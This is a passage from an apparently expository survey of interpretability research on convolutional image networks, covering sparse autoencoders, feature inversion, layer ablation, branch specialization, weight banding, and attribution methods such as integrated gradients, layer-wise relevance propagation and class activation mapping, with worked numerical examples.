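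Gorton calls the paper a very early report and gives examples rather than a systematic count. The curve results come from an autoencoder trained on only one of mixed3b's parallel branches, the one with 5×5 filters. Later tests on the whole module showed that many features are probably spread across branches. Even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight in the 5×5 branch. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated, so training on one branch affects them less than most features, but it can't recover every feature that branch contributes to.

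### One block for every orientation

An autoencoder with enough directions can cover every orientation, but it uses a separate direction for each small range of angles. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, argue that this division comes from the method, not the network. Their alternative groups directions into blocks and limits the number of active blocks rather than active directions. The size of a block's activity shows whether a feature is present, and the position within the block shows which version of the feature it is.

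For example, a block of two directions could represent a curve at angle θ with the coordinates (cos θ, sin θ). The size of this pair is √(cos²θ + sin²θ) = 1 at every angle, so the block is equally active for all curves, and its coordinates give the orientation.

Fel and colleagues trained a model with 16-dimensional blocks on InceptionV1, and one block stayed active across all curve orientations. They rotated a drawn curve through 360 degrees and split the block's changing output into periodic components. The first three repeat every 360, 180 and 120 degrees, so the second is the same for a curve and its opposite. They carried 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance, or 89% together. The researchers conclude that single units and autoencoder features both divide one continuous representation of orientation into pieces.

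Any repeating signal, including noise, can be split into such components, so they needed a baseline. They kept the first component of the real input, replaced everything else with equally strong random noise, and fed the result to the same block.

| Share of variance | Once per turn | Twice | Three times | Four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's response, before the block | 43.6% | 25.9% | 16.8% | 7.4% |
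| Block's output | 58.9% | 18.3% | 12.0% | 7.2% |
| Block's output for the baseline input | 65.6% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |

The second and third components are 470 and 314 times larger than in the baseline, so they don't come from noise or from the block itself. But a set of separately tuned units would also produce them. If each unit's response falls off around its preferred orientation along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 24 degrees, the first four components carry about 52%, 31%, 13% and 4% of the variance, which is not far from the network's own response. Ten detectors and one continuous loop can therefore describe the same activations. Choosing between these descriptions requires evidence about how later layers use the activations, which can't be obtained from the components.

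Fel and colleagues also tested the method on artificial data whose true structure they knew. Its three versions recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of each hidden feature, compared with about 53% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. But they generated the data by adding up a few low-dimensional shapes, the structure that blocks are designed to find. The study comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company with an interest in the success of such methods. Cammarata, who sorted the curve images by hand for the original project, co-wrote the study.

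### How much of a network has anyone explained?

In his 2020 talk, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units quite well, including about 80% of those in the early layers. The first five layers have 1,056 units, so by his estimate the team understood about 2,150 of the remaining 9,000, or just under a quarter. These are the team's own judgements, and some are based on much more study than others. The researchers spent months on the curve detectors, which they had expected to take a week, but a few minutes on many other units.

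Understanding a unit is also only the first of the two steps, and the team read the weights in detail for far fewer units than it understood. Olah said in the same talk that no one understood any non-trivial neural network. If superposition is common, the count of understood units overstates how much of the network is understood, because the layers contain more features than units and some features may never dominate any single unit.

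With sparse autoencoders, researchers can measure coverage differently, as the share of the variance in a layer's activations that the learned directions reproduce. Park, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images*, did this for a convolutional network trained to distinguish nerve cells of healthy people from those of people with Parkinson's disease. With 4,096 directions and a weak penalty, an average of 13.2 directions were active at a time and 24% of the variance was unexplained. Making the penalty 16 times as strong reduced the average to 2.9 but raised the unexplained variance to 72%.

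Park and colleagues used the stronger penalty when they interpreted the directions. A simple classifier trained on the autoencoder's output still reached 88.2% accuracy, compared with 90.3% for one trained on the original network's activations. The unexplained part therefore mattered little for telling the four classes of cell apart, but it could matter to someone who wants to know everything the network computes.

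### Do the same circuits recur?

The months spent studying ten curve detectors in one network from 2014 help explain other networks only if those networks share its circuits. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG-19 and a ResNet, and saw some of the same early features in networks trained on scenes. They called this evidence anecdotal because they had not compared networks systematically.

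Two networks can have similar units without sharing a circuit, because each might compute the same feature differently. *Zoom In* therefore requires the weights to match too. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* shows such a match for this family of detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and a ResNet. The weights leading into the detectors again separate into a fine-texture group and a coarse-texture group, arranged on opposite sides with opposite signs. The detectors also appear at similar depths, between 29% and 33% of the way through AlexNet, InceptionV4 and the ResNet, and about 33% of the way through InceptionV1.

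All these networks are convolutional and were trained on photographs, and both families are in early layers, where there are fewer kinds of feature to find. Matches between later units are harder to establish. As Olah and colleagues note, a unit that detects fur texture in one network and a unit that detects dogs' bodies in another would be active on many of the same photographs.

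## What does each layer or module contribute?

Reading individual weights has explained only small parts of a few networks, but researchers can study a whole layer or module without knowing what each unit does. They either work out what information about the image remains in its activations, or remove it and measure how much accuracy the network loses.

### Rebuilding the image from a layer's activations

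Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, tried to recover a photograph from the activations of a single layer. This is feature inversion. Let Φ(x) be the list of all the layer's activations for an image x, and Φ₀ the list they recorded for the photograph. They looked for

x* = arg min [‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λR(x)].

The first term measures how far the new image's activations are from the recorded ones. R(x) penalises extreme pixel values and large differences between neighbouring pixels. As in activation maximisation, the search starts from random noise and follows the gradient. Unlike the deconvnet, the search uses no switches from the original photograph, so any resemblance to it must come from the recorded activations or the penalty.

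Reconstructions from the first few layers of AlexNet were almost exact copies of the photograph. Those from the later convolutional layers were recognisable but increasingly blurred. Reconstructions from the fully connected layers had similar parts in a different arrangement. For instance, when a photograph of a flamingo was reconstructed from the last layer, the result showed several flamingos, or pieces of them, at different positions and sizes. Repeated runs produced different pictures, but the network would give them all nearly the same class scores.

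The average error for the last layer was 8.5%, lower than for most earlier layers. This error compares the activations of the new image and the photograph, not their pixels, so a low error means that the two have nearly the same class scores, though they may look different. When the penalty was a hundred times weaker, the error fell to 5.3%, but Mahendran and Vedaldi report that images made with a very weak penalty barely resembled natural ones.

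In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) replaced the search with trained networks, one for each layer of AlexNet. Each network learned to predict the photograph from that layer's activations by minimising the squared pixel error. The prediction that minimises this error is the average of all the photographs that could have produced those activations, weighted by how common they are.

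Suppose a layer records only the larger of two pixel values, so the equally common images (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give 1. A search for an image that matches this value returns one whose larger pixel value is 1, while a network trained to reconstruct images returns the average, (0.5, 0.5). Averaging blurs the details that the activations don't determine, and the average may not produce the recorded activations itself. *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016) criticises such networks' reconstructions as over-smoothed for this reason.

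Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions from the upper layers lost the photograph's colours and the positions of its objects, but Dosovitskiy and Brox recovered the colours and rough positions even from the last layer. Colour and position probably affect the last layer's activations only slightly. If so, Mahendran and Vedaldi's search can come close to the recorded activations with an image in the wrong colours, whereas Dosovitskiy and Brox's trained network can learn to use small but consistent differences in the activations.

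A network trained to reconstruct images can also add information that the activations lack. When Dosovitskiy and Brox trained networks on descriptions of greyscale images, the networks often coloured grass and sky correctly, although the descriptions contained no colour. To check that AlexNet's last layer carries colour information, they changed the hue of a red apple in a photograph to green or blue. They could still recover the colour, and a guess based on typical apples would not have produced a blue one. The reconstructions changed little when the researchers set the five largest class scores to zero, so most of the information came from the small scores of the other classes.

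They also trained versions in which AlexNet's own weights could adapt to reconstruction. These recovered the photograph almost perfectly from the fifth convolutional layer. The layer can therefore hold nearly all of the photograph's detail, and AlexNet loses detail there mainly because it was trained to label images correctly.

### What a linear classifier can read

A layer can't contain information about the image that the previous layer lacked, but it can make the information easier to use. Zeiler and Fergus measured this by keeping the ImageNet weights of their redesigned AlexNet fixed and training a linear support vector machine, which scores each class by a weighted sum, on the output of each layer. The test images came from Caltech-101 and Caltech-256, two smaller collections of object photographs.

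| Layer | Accuracy on Caltech-101 (30 training images per class) | Accuracy on Caltech-256 (60 training images per class) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.8% | 24.6% |
| 2 | 66.2% | 39.6% |
| 3 | 72.3% | 46.0% |
| 4 | 76.6% | 51.3% |
| 5 | 86.2% | 65.6% |
| 7 | 85.5% | 71.7% |

A layer can improve classification accuracy while discarding detail from the image. Suppose a classifier must separate two-pixel images whose pixels differ, (1, 0) and (0, 1), from those whose pixels match, (0, 0) and (1, 1). No weighted sum of the two pixels can do this. But if a layer computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), its outputs add up to 1 when the pixels differ and 0 when they match, so a linear classifier can use them to separate the two groups. The layer discards the overall brightness, since it gives the same output for (0, 0) and (1, 1).

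Part of the rise may come from the shorter output of later layers. Layer 1 passes on 290,400 values and layer 5 only 9,216, and with so few training images, a classifier is more likely to pick up accidental patterns in the longer list. The fully connected layers helped only on Caltech-256, and the small drop on Caltech-101 is within the reported variation. These classifiers also measure only what information a layer makes available, and the network's own later layers may not use all of it.

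### Training without some of the layers

Zeiler and Fergus also built versions of the original AlexNet with some layers missing, and trained each from scratch.

| Layers left out | Top-1 training error | Top-1 validation error | Top-5 validation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 40.5% | 18.1% |
| 7 | 27.4% | 40.0% | 18.4% |
| 6 and 7 (fully connected) | 27.4% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| 3 and 4 (convolutional) | 41.8% | 45.4% | 22.1% |
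| 3, 4, 6 and 7 | 71.1% | 71.3% | 50.1% |

Without layers 6 and 7, the top-5 error rose by 4.3 percentage points, a little more than without layers 3 and 4. Zeiler and Fergus called the increase in error "slight" in their preprint and kept the word in the conference version, where they specify that they mean the top-5 error. Yet in the same paper they write that an improvement of 1.7 points "significantly outperforms" AlexNet. "Slight" fairly describes only the increase of 0.3 points from leaving out layer 7 alone.

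Judging by the training errors, the two pairs of layers seem to matter for different reasons. The network fitted even its training images less well without layers 3 and 4, whereas removing layers 6 and 7 made it fit them better than the full network but make more mistakes on new images. Zeiler and Fergus applied dropout, which switches off random neurons during training to reduce overfitting, only in layers 6 and 7. The second result may therefore come from losing dropout rather than from losing anything these layers compute.

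Removing all four layers raised the error by 32 points, compared with about 8 if the effects of removing each pair had added up. Each pair can therefore largely make up for the absence of the other. Zeiler and Fergus conclude that a minimum depth matters more than any one section. The number of parameters is a less likely explanation, because layers 6 and 7 contain most of them and the network performed fairly well without those two layers.

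### Removing blocks from a trained network

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, trained a 15-layer VGG network and a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, then removed parts and tested the networks without retraining them. Retraining could have let the remaining layers learn to perform the functions of the missing ones.

Removing any single layer from the VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance. In the ResNet, removing one of the 54 residual blocks had no noticeable effect on the error, except for the few blocks that also shrink the feature maps, whose removal raised it modestly. With ten blocks missing, the error was still only about 20%. Swapping more and more pairs of blocks also raised the error gradually. A 200-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet tolerated the loss of single blocks similarly well.

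The skip connections make this possible. Two residual blocks in a row turn an input x into

x + F₁(x) + F₂(x + F₁(x)).

Two consecutive blocks in a residual network turn an input x into x + F₁(x) + F₂(x + F₁(x)). Removing the first block leaves x + F₂(x). The second block then receives x instead of x + F₁(x), which is nearly the same if F₁(x) is small. If a layer is removed from a VGG network, the next layer receives the output of a different layer from the one it was trained on.

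Veit and colleagues describe a ResNet as a collection of routes, since the signal can pass through each block or skip it. With 54 blocks there are 2⁵⁴ routes, and removing one block leaves half of them intact. They compare this to an ensemble, a group of networks whose outputs are combined and which can lose one network with little effect on the result. They accept that the comparison is not exact. The routes share the same blocks, and F₂ acts on the sum of x and F₁(x), so its effect does not split neatly into one part per route.

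Removing a part from a trained network shows whether that network depends on it, while retraining without the part shows whether the architecture can do the task without it. The VGG network collapsed when it lost a layer, but a 14-layer version might still work if trained from the start. AlexNet did almost as well when trained without layer 7. The ResNet still worked after losing a block, but that block may have contributed something, because other blocks may do similar work. The same applies when single units are silenced.

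### Residual blocks as successive refinements

The ensemble account does not explain how a block can still work when its input has changed. *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber, 2016) offers an explanation based on the few stages that make up a ResNet, within which the feature maps stay the same size. It proposes that the first block of a stage makes a rough estimate of a set of features and the later blocks improve it, so each channel stands for the same feature throughout the stage.

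For example, a channel that measures fur might have the values 2.0, 2.6, 2.4 and 2.5 after four successive blocks. Without the second block, the third would receive 2.0 instead of 2.6, which is a less accurate measure of fur but still a measure of it. This would explain why Veit and colleagues could swap blocks within a stage. It would also explain why the blocks that shrink the feature maps matter more, since they start a new set of features.

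If the account is right, a channel's value after each block should equal the feature's true value on average over many images. Greff and colleagues checked this on 5,000 images with a 50-layer ResNet. The average error was close to zero in the first three stages, and its spread shrank from block to block. In the fourth stage the values were too low.

This is fairly weak evidence. The average will be near zero if each block's additions cancel out over many images, which Greff and colleagues say is likely anyway with batch normalisation. Nobody knows a feature's true value, so the spread has to be measured against a substitute, most obviously the feature's value at the end of the stage. That spread would shrink even if every block added unrelated random amounts, because fewer additions remain after each block. The removal and swapping experiments support the account better, since they would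 fail if a channel changed its meaning at every block.

### Modules that adjust to the image

Squeeze-and-excitation blocks, which Jie Hu and colleagues introduced in 2017, rescale whole channels differently for each image. The block averages each feature map to a single number and passes the averages through two small fully connected layers, which produce a factor between 0 and 1 for every channel. It then multiplies each feature map by its factor. A factor of 0.9 turns an activation of 5 into 4.5, and a factor of 0.2 turns it into 1. A unit's influence therefore depends on the rest of the image as well as on the weights leading out of the unit.

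Highway networks, a relative of ResNets, have a similar mechanism for each unit:

y = H(x) · T(x) + x · (1 − T(x)).

Here H(x) is a newly computed value and T(x), the gate, is a number between 0 and 1. The block copies its input when T(x) = 0 and replaces it with H(x) when T(x) = 1. Greff and colleagues report that earlier work on trained highway networks found only a few gates open for any one image, and different gates open for different images. Averages over a whole dataset would therefore overstate how much of a block is active for a single image.

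### Parallel branches

AlexNet was built to run on two graphics processors, so its early layers have two groups of channels that are not connected until after the second layer. In the first layer, one group learned black-and-white edges and stripes, and the other learned broad patches of colour. Mahendran and Vedaldi found the same division when they used inversion to rebuild photographs from each group separately. One group yielded coarse colour, and the other yielded fine differences in brightness.

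In *Branch Specialization*, Voss, Goh and colleagues (2021) report that this division reappears when they retrain AlexNet, split the first layers of other architectures or train on scenes instead of ImageNet. They also found specialised branches in the deeper layers of InceptionV1. All nine units in the module mixed3a that distinguish colour from black and white are in the branch with 5×5 filters, which has only 32 of the module's 256 units. If units were distributed at random, the probability of this would be about (32/256)⁹, or less than one in 100 million. In mixed3b, all 30 curve-related units are in the 5×5 branch, which has 96 of the module's 480 units. The probability of that happening at random is less than one in 10²⁰.

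These calculations assume that the researchers chose the families of units before seeing where they were. If they didn't, the probabilities are too low, but they are so tiny that even a large correction would leave them small. A more serious problem is that the branches also differ in filter size. Voss and colleagues reply that if filter size alone were responsible, the 5×5 branches of both modules would specialise in the same kind of unit, because the modules are neighbours and contain similar features. Instead, one branch specialises in colour and the other in curves. Filter size is therefore an incomplete explanation, though curve detectors may still benefit from a larger window.

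Branches may only bring out a division that ordinary layers also have. Voss and colleagues looked for patterns in how strongly units in the first convolutional layer of InceptionV1 connect to units in the second, since neither layer is branched. The main pattern separated colour units from black-and-white ones, and the next seemed to separate fine detail from coarse. They therefore expected that a layer with more than two branches would also divide its units by fineness. In a small network with its first layer split into four branches, the branches differed in both colour and fineness.

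They also suggest treating residual blocks as branches, because each block adds its output to the same running sum. In very deep ResNets, such as one with 152 layers, they usually see the blocks specialise. This specialisation is compatible with successive refinement if each block improves only some of the features.

*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) extended the search to the modules mixed4a to mixed4e, where many units are polysemantic. It used sparse autoencoders that keep only the 32 strongest directions for each input, and measured how much of each direction lies in each branch. In mixed4a, the 5×5 branch seemed to specialise in complex shapes, as Voss and colleagues had suspected. In the next four modules, that branch held many animal features, including animals in particular poses in mixed4b and particular species in mixed4d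 and mixed4e. Colour features were concentrated in the 1×1 branch of mixed4d.

Bozoukov's short workshop paper gives examples rather than a full count of the features in each branch. Brokman and Gilboa (2022), in *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition*, had already described earlier observations of branch specialisation as qualitative, and much of Bozoukov's evidence is also qualitative. ImageNet has many animal classes, so animal features should be common in other branches as well, and only a count could show how unevenly they are spread.

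The measurements are also hard to interpret because a share of the norm can be calculated in two ways. One direction in mixed4c, for animals near the bottom of the picture, has about 40% of its norm in the 5×5 branch, which has 64 of the module's 512 channels. If this is a share of the squared norm, a direction spread evenly over all channels would have 12.5% there, so 40% would show clear specialisation. If it is a ratio of norms, an even spread would give √0.125, or about 35%, so 40% would be only slightly above an even spread.

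### Pooling and the position of objects

Max-pooling makes a network less sensitive to some small shifts. For example, keeping the larger value of each pair in a row of activations 0, 7, 0, 0 gives 7, 0. The result is the same if the 7 moves one position to the left, but becomes 0, 7 if it moves one position to the right, into the next pair. Further pooling layers repeat this on a larger scale, so later layers can be unaffected by larger shifts.

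Zeiler and Fergus shifted, scaled and rotated five photographs and measured how the network's activations changed. Small transformations changed the first layer's activations dramatically and the seventh layer's much less. The class probabilities were stable under shifts and scaling but usually not under rotation, except for objects with rotational symmetry. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of pooling, because the network had trained on differently positioned crops of each training image, which would also teach it to tolerate shifts.

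Pooling also discards detail. In the versions of AlexNet that Dosovitskiy and Brox trained for reconstruction, even the first layer produced fairly poor images. They attributed this to the layer's stride of 4 and the max-pooling that follows it, and found much lower errors without that stride.

### Stripes in the last convolutional layer

Global average pooling reduces each feature map to its average before the fully connected layer, so the result is the same whether a unit was active at the top of the image or at the bottom. In *Weight Banding*, Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021) connect this loss of position to a pattern in the weights just before the pooling. For each unit in the last convolutional layer, they condensed the weights from all the earlier channels into three groups and displayed these as red, green and blue. The resulting pictures showed horizontal stripes in InceptionV1,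 ResNet-50 and VGG-19.

A horizontal stripe means that a filter's weights vary with height within its window but hardly from left to right. Petrov and colleagues first suspected a bug, so they trained a small network on photographs rotated by 90 degrees. The stripes became vertical, which shows that the pattern comes from the photographs. Height is probably more informative than horizontal position in photographs because sky tends to be above and ground below. The researchers suggest that the filters record vertical relationships before pooling removes them.

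AlexNet's last convolutional layer has no stripes, and it feeds directly into a fully connected layer with separate weights for each position. When Petrov and colleagues removed global average pooling from their small network, its stripes disappeared too. The change gave the fully connected layer 49 times as many weights and led to overfitting, so they tried averaging only along each row, which kept the height. The stripes then disappeared from the last layer but unexpectedly appeared clearly in the one before it.

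Petrov and colleagues repeated the two main tests on the three standard networks. Rotating the photographs turned the stripes in all of them. Removing the pooling eliminated the stripes in InceptionV1 and ResNet-50 but not in VGG-19, so global average pooling can't be the only cause. They don't know whether the stripes help or harm the network. They think channels might be free to represent other things if positional information could reach the end of the network by another route.

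## How is a class score divided among the parts of an image?

Attribution methods help explain why a network gave one particular photograph a high score for "cat", whereas removing a layer or module shows what the network depends on across thousands of photographs. These methods give every pixel or region a number for its part in a chosen score and display the numbers as a heatmap. The numbers add up to the score in some methods, but in others they only indicate how sensitive the score is to each pixel, though the two kinds of heatmap can look much the same.

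### Sensitivity and contribution

The gradient maps of Simonyan and colleagues measure how sensitive the class score is to each pixel, not how much each pixel contributes to it. In a linear classifier, a pixel with weight w and value x adds wx to the score, while the gradient is w. A pixel with weight 5 and value 0 therefore has a larger gradient than a pixel with weight 1 and value 3, but the first adds nothing to the score and the second adds 3. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) argues that a feature should count as relevant only if the classifier reacts to it and it is present in the image.

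Multiplying each gradient by the pixel's value solves the problem for linear classifiers, but not for networks. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show this with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

The output is 1 − 1 = 0 at x = 0, rises steadily to 1 at x = 1, and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, because a small change in x doesn't affect the output, and multiplying the gradient by x still gives 0. Yet the whole increase in the output from 0 to 1 comes from raising x from 0 to 2.

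Class probabilities flatten out in a similar way. A class's probability p changes with its own score at a rate of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when p is 0.999. As p approaches 1, the gradient of the probability shrinks at every pixel.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' solution is to collect gradients on the way to the image as well as at the image itself. They choose a baseline x′, usually a black image, to represent the absence of any object. They then blend gradually from the baseline to the photograph x, average each pixel's gradient over the blends, and multiply the average by the pixel's total change:

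IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + t(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dt.

Here F is the network's output, i is the pixel and t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the photograph. In the one-input example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 between x = 0 and x = 1, and 0 between x = 1 and x = 2. The average gradient is therefore 0.5. Multiplying it by the change in the input, 2, gives 1, which is the whole rise in the output.

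This method, called integrated gradients, always accounts for the whole change:

Σ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′).

The rule holds because each short step along the path changes the output by the sum, over all pixels, of the gradient times the change in the pixel, and these changes add up to the total change in the output. A computer can only sample the path, but Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 blends usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct value. They recommend checking the sum and using more blends if it is too far off.

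The shares depend on the baseline. For the same function at x = 2, a baseline of 0.5 gives x a share of 0.5, and a baseline of 1 gives it a share of zero, since f(1) is already 1. In an image, any pixel that has the same value as its baseline gets a share of zero. With a black baseline, the perfectly black parts of a cat's fur therefore get no share of the score, even if the network recognised the cat by its colour.

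Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline with a score near zero and no visible content. The second condition rules out adversarial images, which can have a score near zero for "elephant" but show something else that leaves traces in the heatmap. Black images and random noise both meet the two conditions, but the researchers prefer black, partly because it can give cleaner pictures of edges. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) still described the choice of baseline as an open research question.

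The baseline also affects what a negative share means. With a black baseline, it means that brightening a pixel from black to its actual value lowered the output on average. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina, the edges of lesions got positive shares and their interiors got negative ones. They concluded that the network focuses on the boundary, but a network that detects dark spots could produce the same picture.

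### Is there one correct way to divide a score?

Sundararajan and colleagues defend their method with axioms, properties they think any attribution method should have. They distrust experimental tests because a strange heatmap may come from the method, the network or the altered images used in the test. One axiom, implementation invariance, is that two networks that give the same output for every input should get the same attributions, even if their weights differ. Another is that inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values should get equal shares. They argue that, among methods that follow a single path from baseline to image, only the one that takes a straight line meets this condition.

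In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that other researchers have found counterexamples to the original claims of uniqueness. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn provide four new sets of axioms that each single out integrated gradients within a class of methods. This strengthens the case for the method, but only for people who accept one of those sets.

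Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which two reasonable methods disagree. In it, the output is the smaller of two inputs, min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). On the straight line from the baseline to the input, x₁ is always the smaller, so integrated gradients assigns 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. The Shapley–Shubik method, which comes from economics, changes the inputs one at a time from baseline to actual value, in every possible order, and averages the results. Whichever input changes second raises the output from 0 to 1, so each gets ½.

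Both sets of shares add up to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one seems somewhat subjective. An input with a share of zero can still be necessary. Integrated gradients gives x₂ no credit, but setting x₂ to 0 would reduce the output to 0.

### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad, which Daniel Smilkov and colleagues introduced in 2017, also averages gradients, but over copies of the photograph with random noise added. The averaging is meant to remove the speckle that makes plain gradient maps hard to read. In the one-input example at x = 2, noise with a standard deviation of 1 puts about 16% of the copies below x = 1, where the gradient is 1, so the average is about 0.16. The result therefore reflects the function's rise nearby. But it still measures sensitivity, averaged over a neighbourhood whose size the researcher chooses, and it doesn't add up to the score.

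### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, divide the score by working back through the layers. In layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, the class score is the starting amount of "relevance". Each neuron distributes its relevance among the neurons that feed into it, until all of it reaches the pixels. The conservation rule requires the total to stay the same at every layer:

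score = Σ R (last hidden layer) = … = Σ R (pixels).

The simplest rule distributes relevance in proportion to what each input contributed on the forward pass. If input i has activation aᵢ and its weight to neuron j is wᵢⱼ, it contributes zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ. Its share of the neuron's relevance Rⱼ is

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ,

where zⱼ is the sum of all the contributions and the bias. An input usually feeds several neurons, and its own relevance is the sum of what it gets from each of them.

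For example, if a neuron has a relevance of 10, no bias, and three inputs with activations 2, 1 and 3 and weights 3, 2 and −1, the inputs contribute 6, 2 and −3, which add up to 5. Their shares of the relevance are therefore 6/5 × 10 = 12, 2/5 × 10 = 4 and −3/5 × 10 = −6, which add up to the original 10. The third input gets negative relevance because it lowered the neuron's activation.

If positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, this rule produces very large shares. Contributions of 6, 2 and −7.9 sum to 0.1, so the first input's share is 60 times the relevance being divided. Several other rules limit this effect. The ε rule adds a small constant to the divisor, or subtracts it if the divisor is negative. The γ rule increases every positive weight by a chosen fraction. The αβ rule divides positive and negative contributions separately, giving the positive side α times the relevance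 and the negative side −β times, with α − β = 1. Bach and colleagues use the opposite sign for β, so they write the condition as α + β = 1. The table applies each rule to the three inputs above.

| Rule | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 12 | 4 | −6 | 10 |
| ε = 1 | 10 | 3.3 | −5 | 8.3 |
| γ = 0.25 | 10.7 | 3.6 | −4.3 | 10 |
| α = 1, β = 0 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 10 |
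| α = 2, β = 1 | 15 | 5 | −10 | 10 |

The ε rule loses some relevance, though much less at realistic settings such as the ε = 0.001 in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020). If the score is positive, setting α to 1 and β to 0 removes all negative relevance, so the heatmap can't show evidence against the class.

### Why different layers get different rules

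Applying the basic rule at every layer of a ReLU network gives each pixel a relevance equal to its value times its gradient, so the rule adds little to the gradient. Suppose an active neuron's relevance equals its activation times its gradient. The rule divides this relevance by the activation, which leaves the gradient, then multiplies by an input's contribution aᵢwᵢⱼ. This gives aᵢ times the gradient that passes back along that connection. Summed over all the input's connections, this is the input's activation times its own gradient. The same happens at every layer down to the pixels. *ECQx* (2021), a paper on compressing networks, explains that gradients become noisier as networks get deeper, which makes the heatmap noisier too.

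Practitioners therefore combine rules. The CLEVR-XAI study tested one combination that used the ε rule in the last three layers and the αβ rule (α = 1, β = 0) in the layers below. It also tried special rules for the pixels. Another common choice for lower layers is the γ rule, and *LRP Rule Overview*, part of the documentation for the Julia-XAI software, lists a default of γ = 0.25. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) explains that lower layers need smoother rules because they are closest to the picture that people will look at.

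That reason has more to do with legibility than faithfulness. The best settings also vary between networks. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that α = 2 and β = 1 worked well on a version of AlexNet, while α = 1 and β = 0 were more stable on the deeper GoogLeNet. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), the ε rule suits language models, whereas the αβ or γ rule works better for convolutional layers.

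In a ResNet, relevance must also be divided between a skip connection and a block wherever their outputs are added. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* (2024) considers splitting it equally or in proportion to the two outputs, and either way the total is conserved. If the skip connection supplies 3, the block supplies 1 and the relevance is 8, an equal split gives each 4, while a proportional split gives the skip connection 6 and the block 2.

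Conservation is a weak requirement. Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints that many procedures can satisfy, and they give an example of a useless procedure that conserves the total. It divides the score among the pixels in proportion to the absolute size of their contributions, so even pixels that counted against the class appear to support it.

Biases make conservation only approximate. In Sundararajan and colleagues' example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the leading 1 is a bias. At x = 2 the ReLU outputs 0, so the bias accounts for the entire output and receives all the relevance. LRP therefore gives x zero, as the gradient does, although Sundararajan and colleagues count LRP among the methods that avoid this problem. Bach and colleagues allow the bias's share to be redistributed among the inputs, and then x receives the full 1.

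All the rules in the table also use zero as an implicit baseline, because an input with the value 0 contributes nothing and so gets no relevance. Bach and colleagues point out that part of the evidence for a handwritten "1" is the absence of the top bar that would make it a "7". A heatmap can show this only if the empty background has a value other than 0. The background had a nonzero value in one of their experiments because they had shifted the pixel values to average zero.

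Sundararajan and colleagues mainly object that LRP violates implementation invariance. For example, suppose two networks take inputs that are never negative. One computes x₁ + x₂ directly. The other computes h₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁, then outputs h₁ − h₂, which is also x₁ + x₂. When both inputs are 1, both networks output 2. Under the αβ rule with α = 1 and β = 0, each input to the first network gets a relevance of 1. In the second network, h₁ gets all the relevance, and the rule divides it 2 to 1 between the inputs, so x₁ gets 1.33 and x₂ gets 0.67.

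Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a defect because training might produce either set of weights for accidental reasons. It matters less to someone who wants to know how a particular network computes its output, since the two networks do perform different calculations. But then each rule should have a justification other than how the heatmap looks, because the rules give different answers even for the same set of weights.

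### Class activation mapping

For some networks, the last step from feature maps to class score can be divided without any choice of baseline or rule. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, noticed this in networks that average each feature map of the last convolutional layer and pass the averages to one linear layer. If Aₖ(i, j) is the activation of unit k at position (i, j), Z is the number of positions and wₖ is the unit's weight for the class, then

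score = Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j) = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ [Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j)].

The two expressions contain the same terms in a different order. The sum in square brackets gives one value per position, and together these values form the class activation map (CAM).

For example, suppose the last layer has two units, with these feature maps:

A₁ = [[4, 0], [0, 0]] and A₂ = [[0, 0], [0, 2]].

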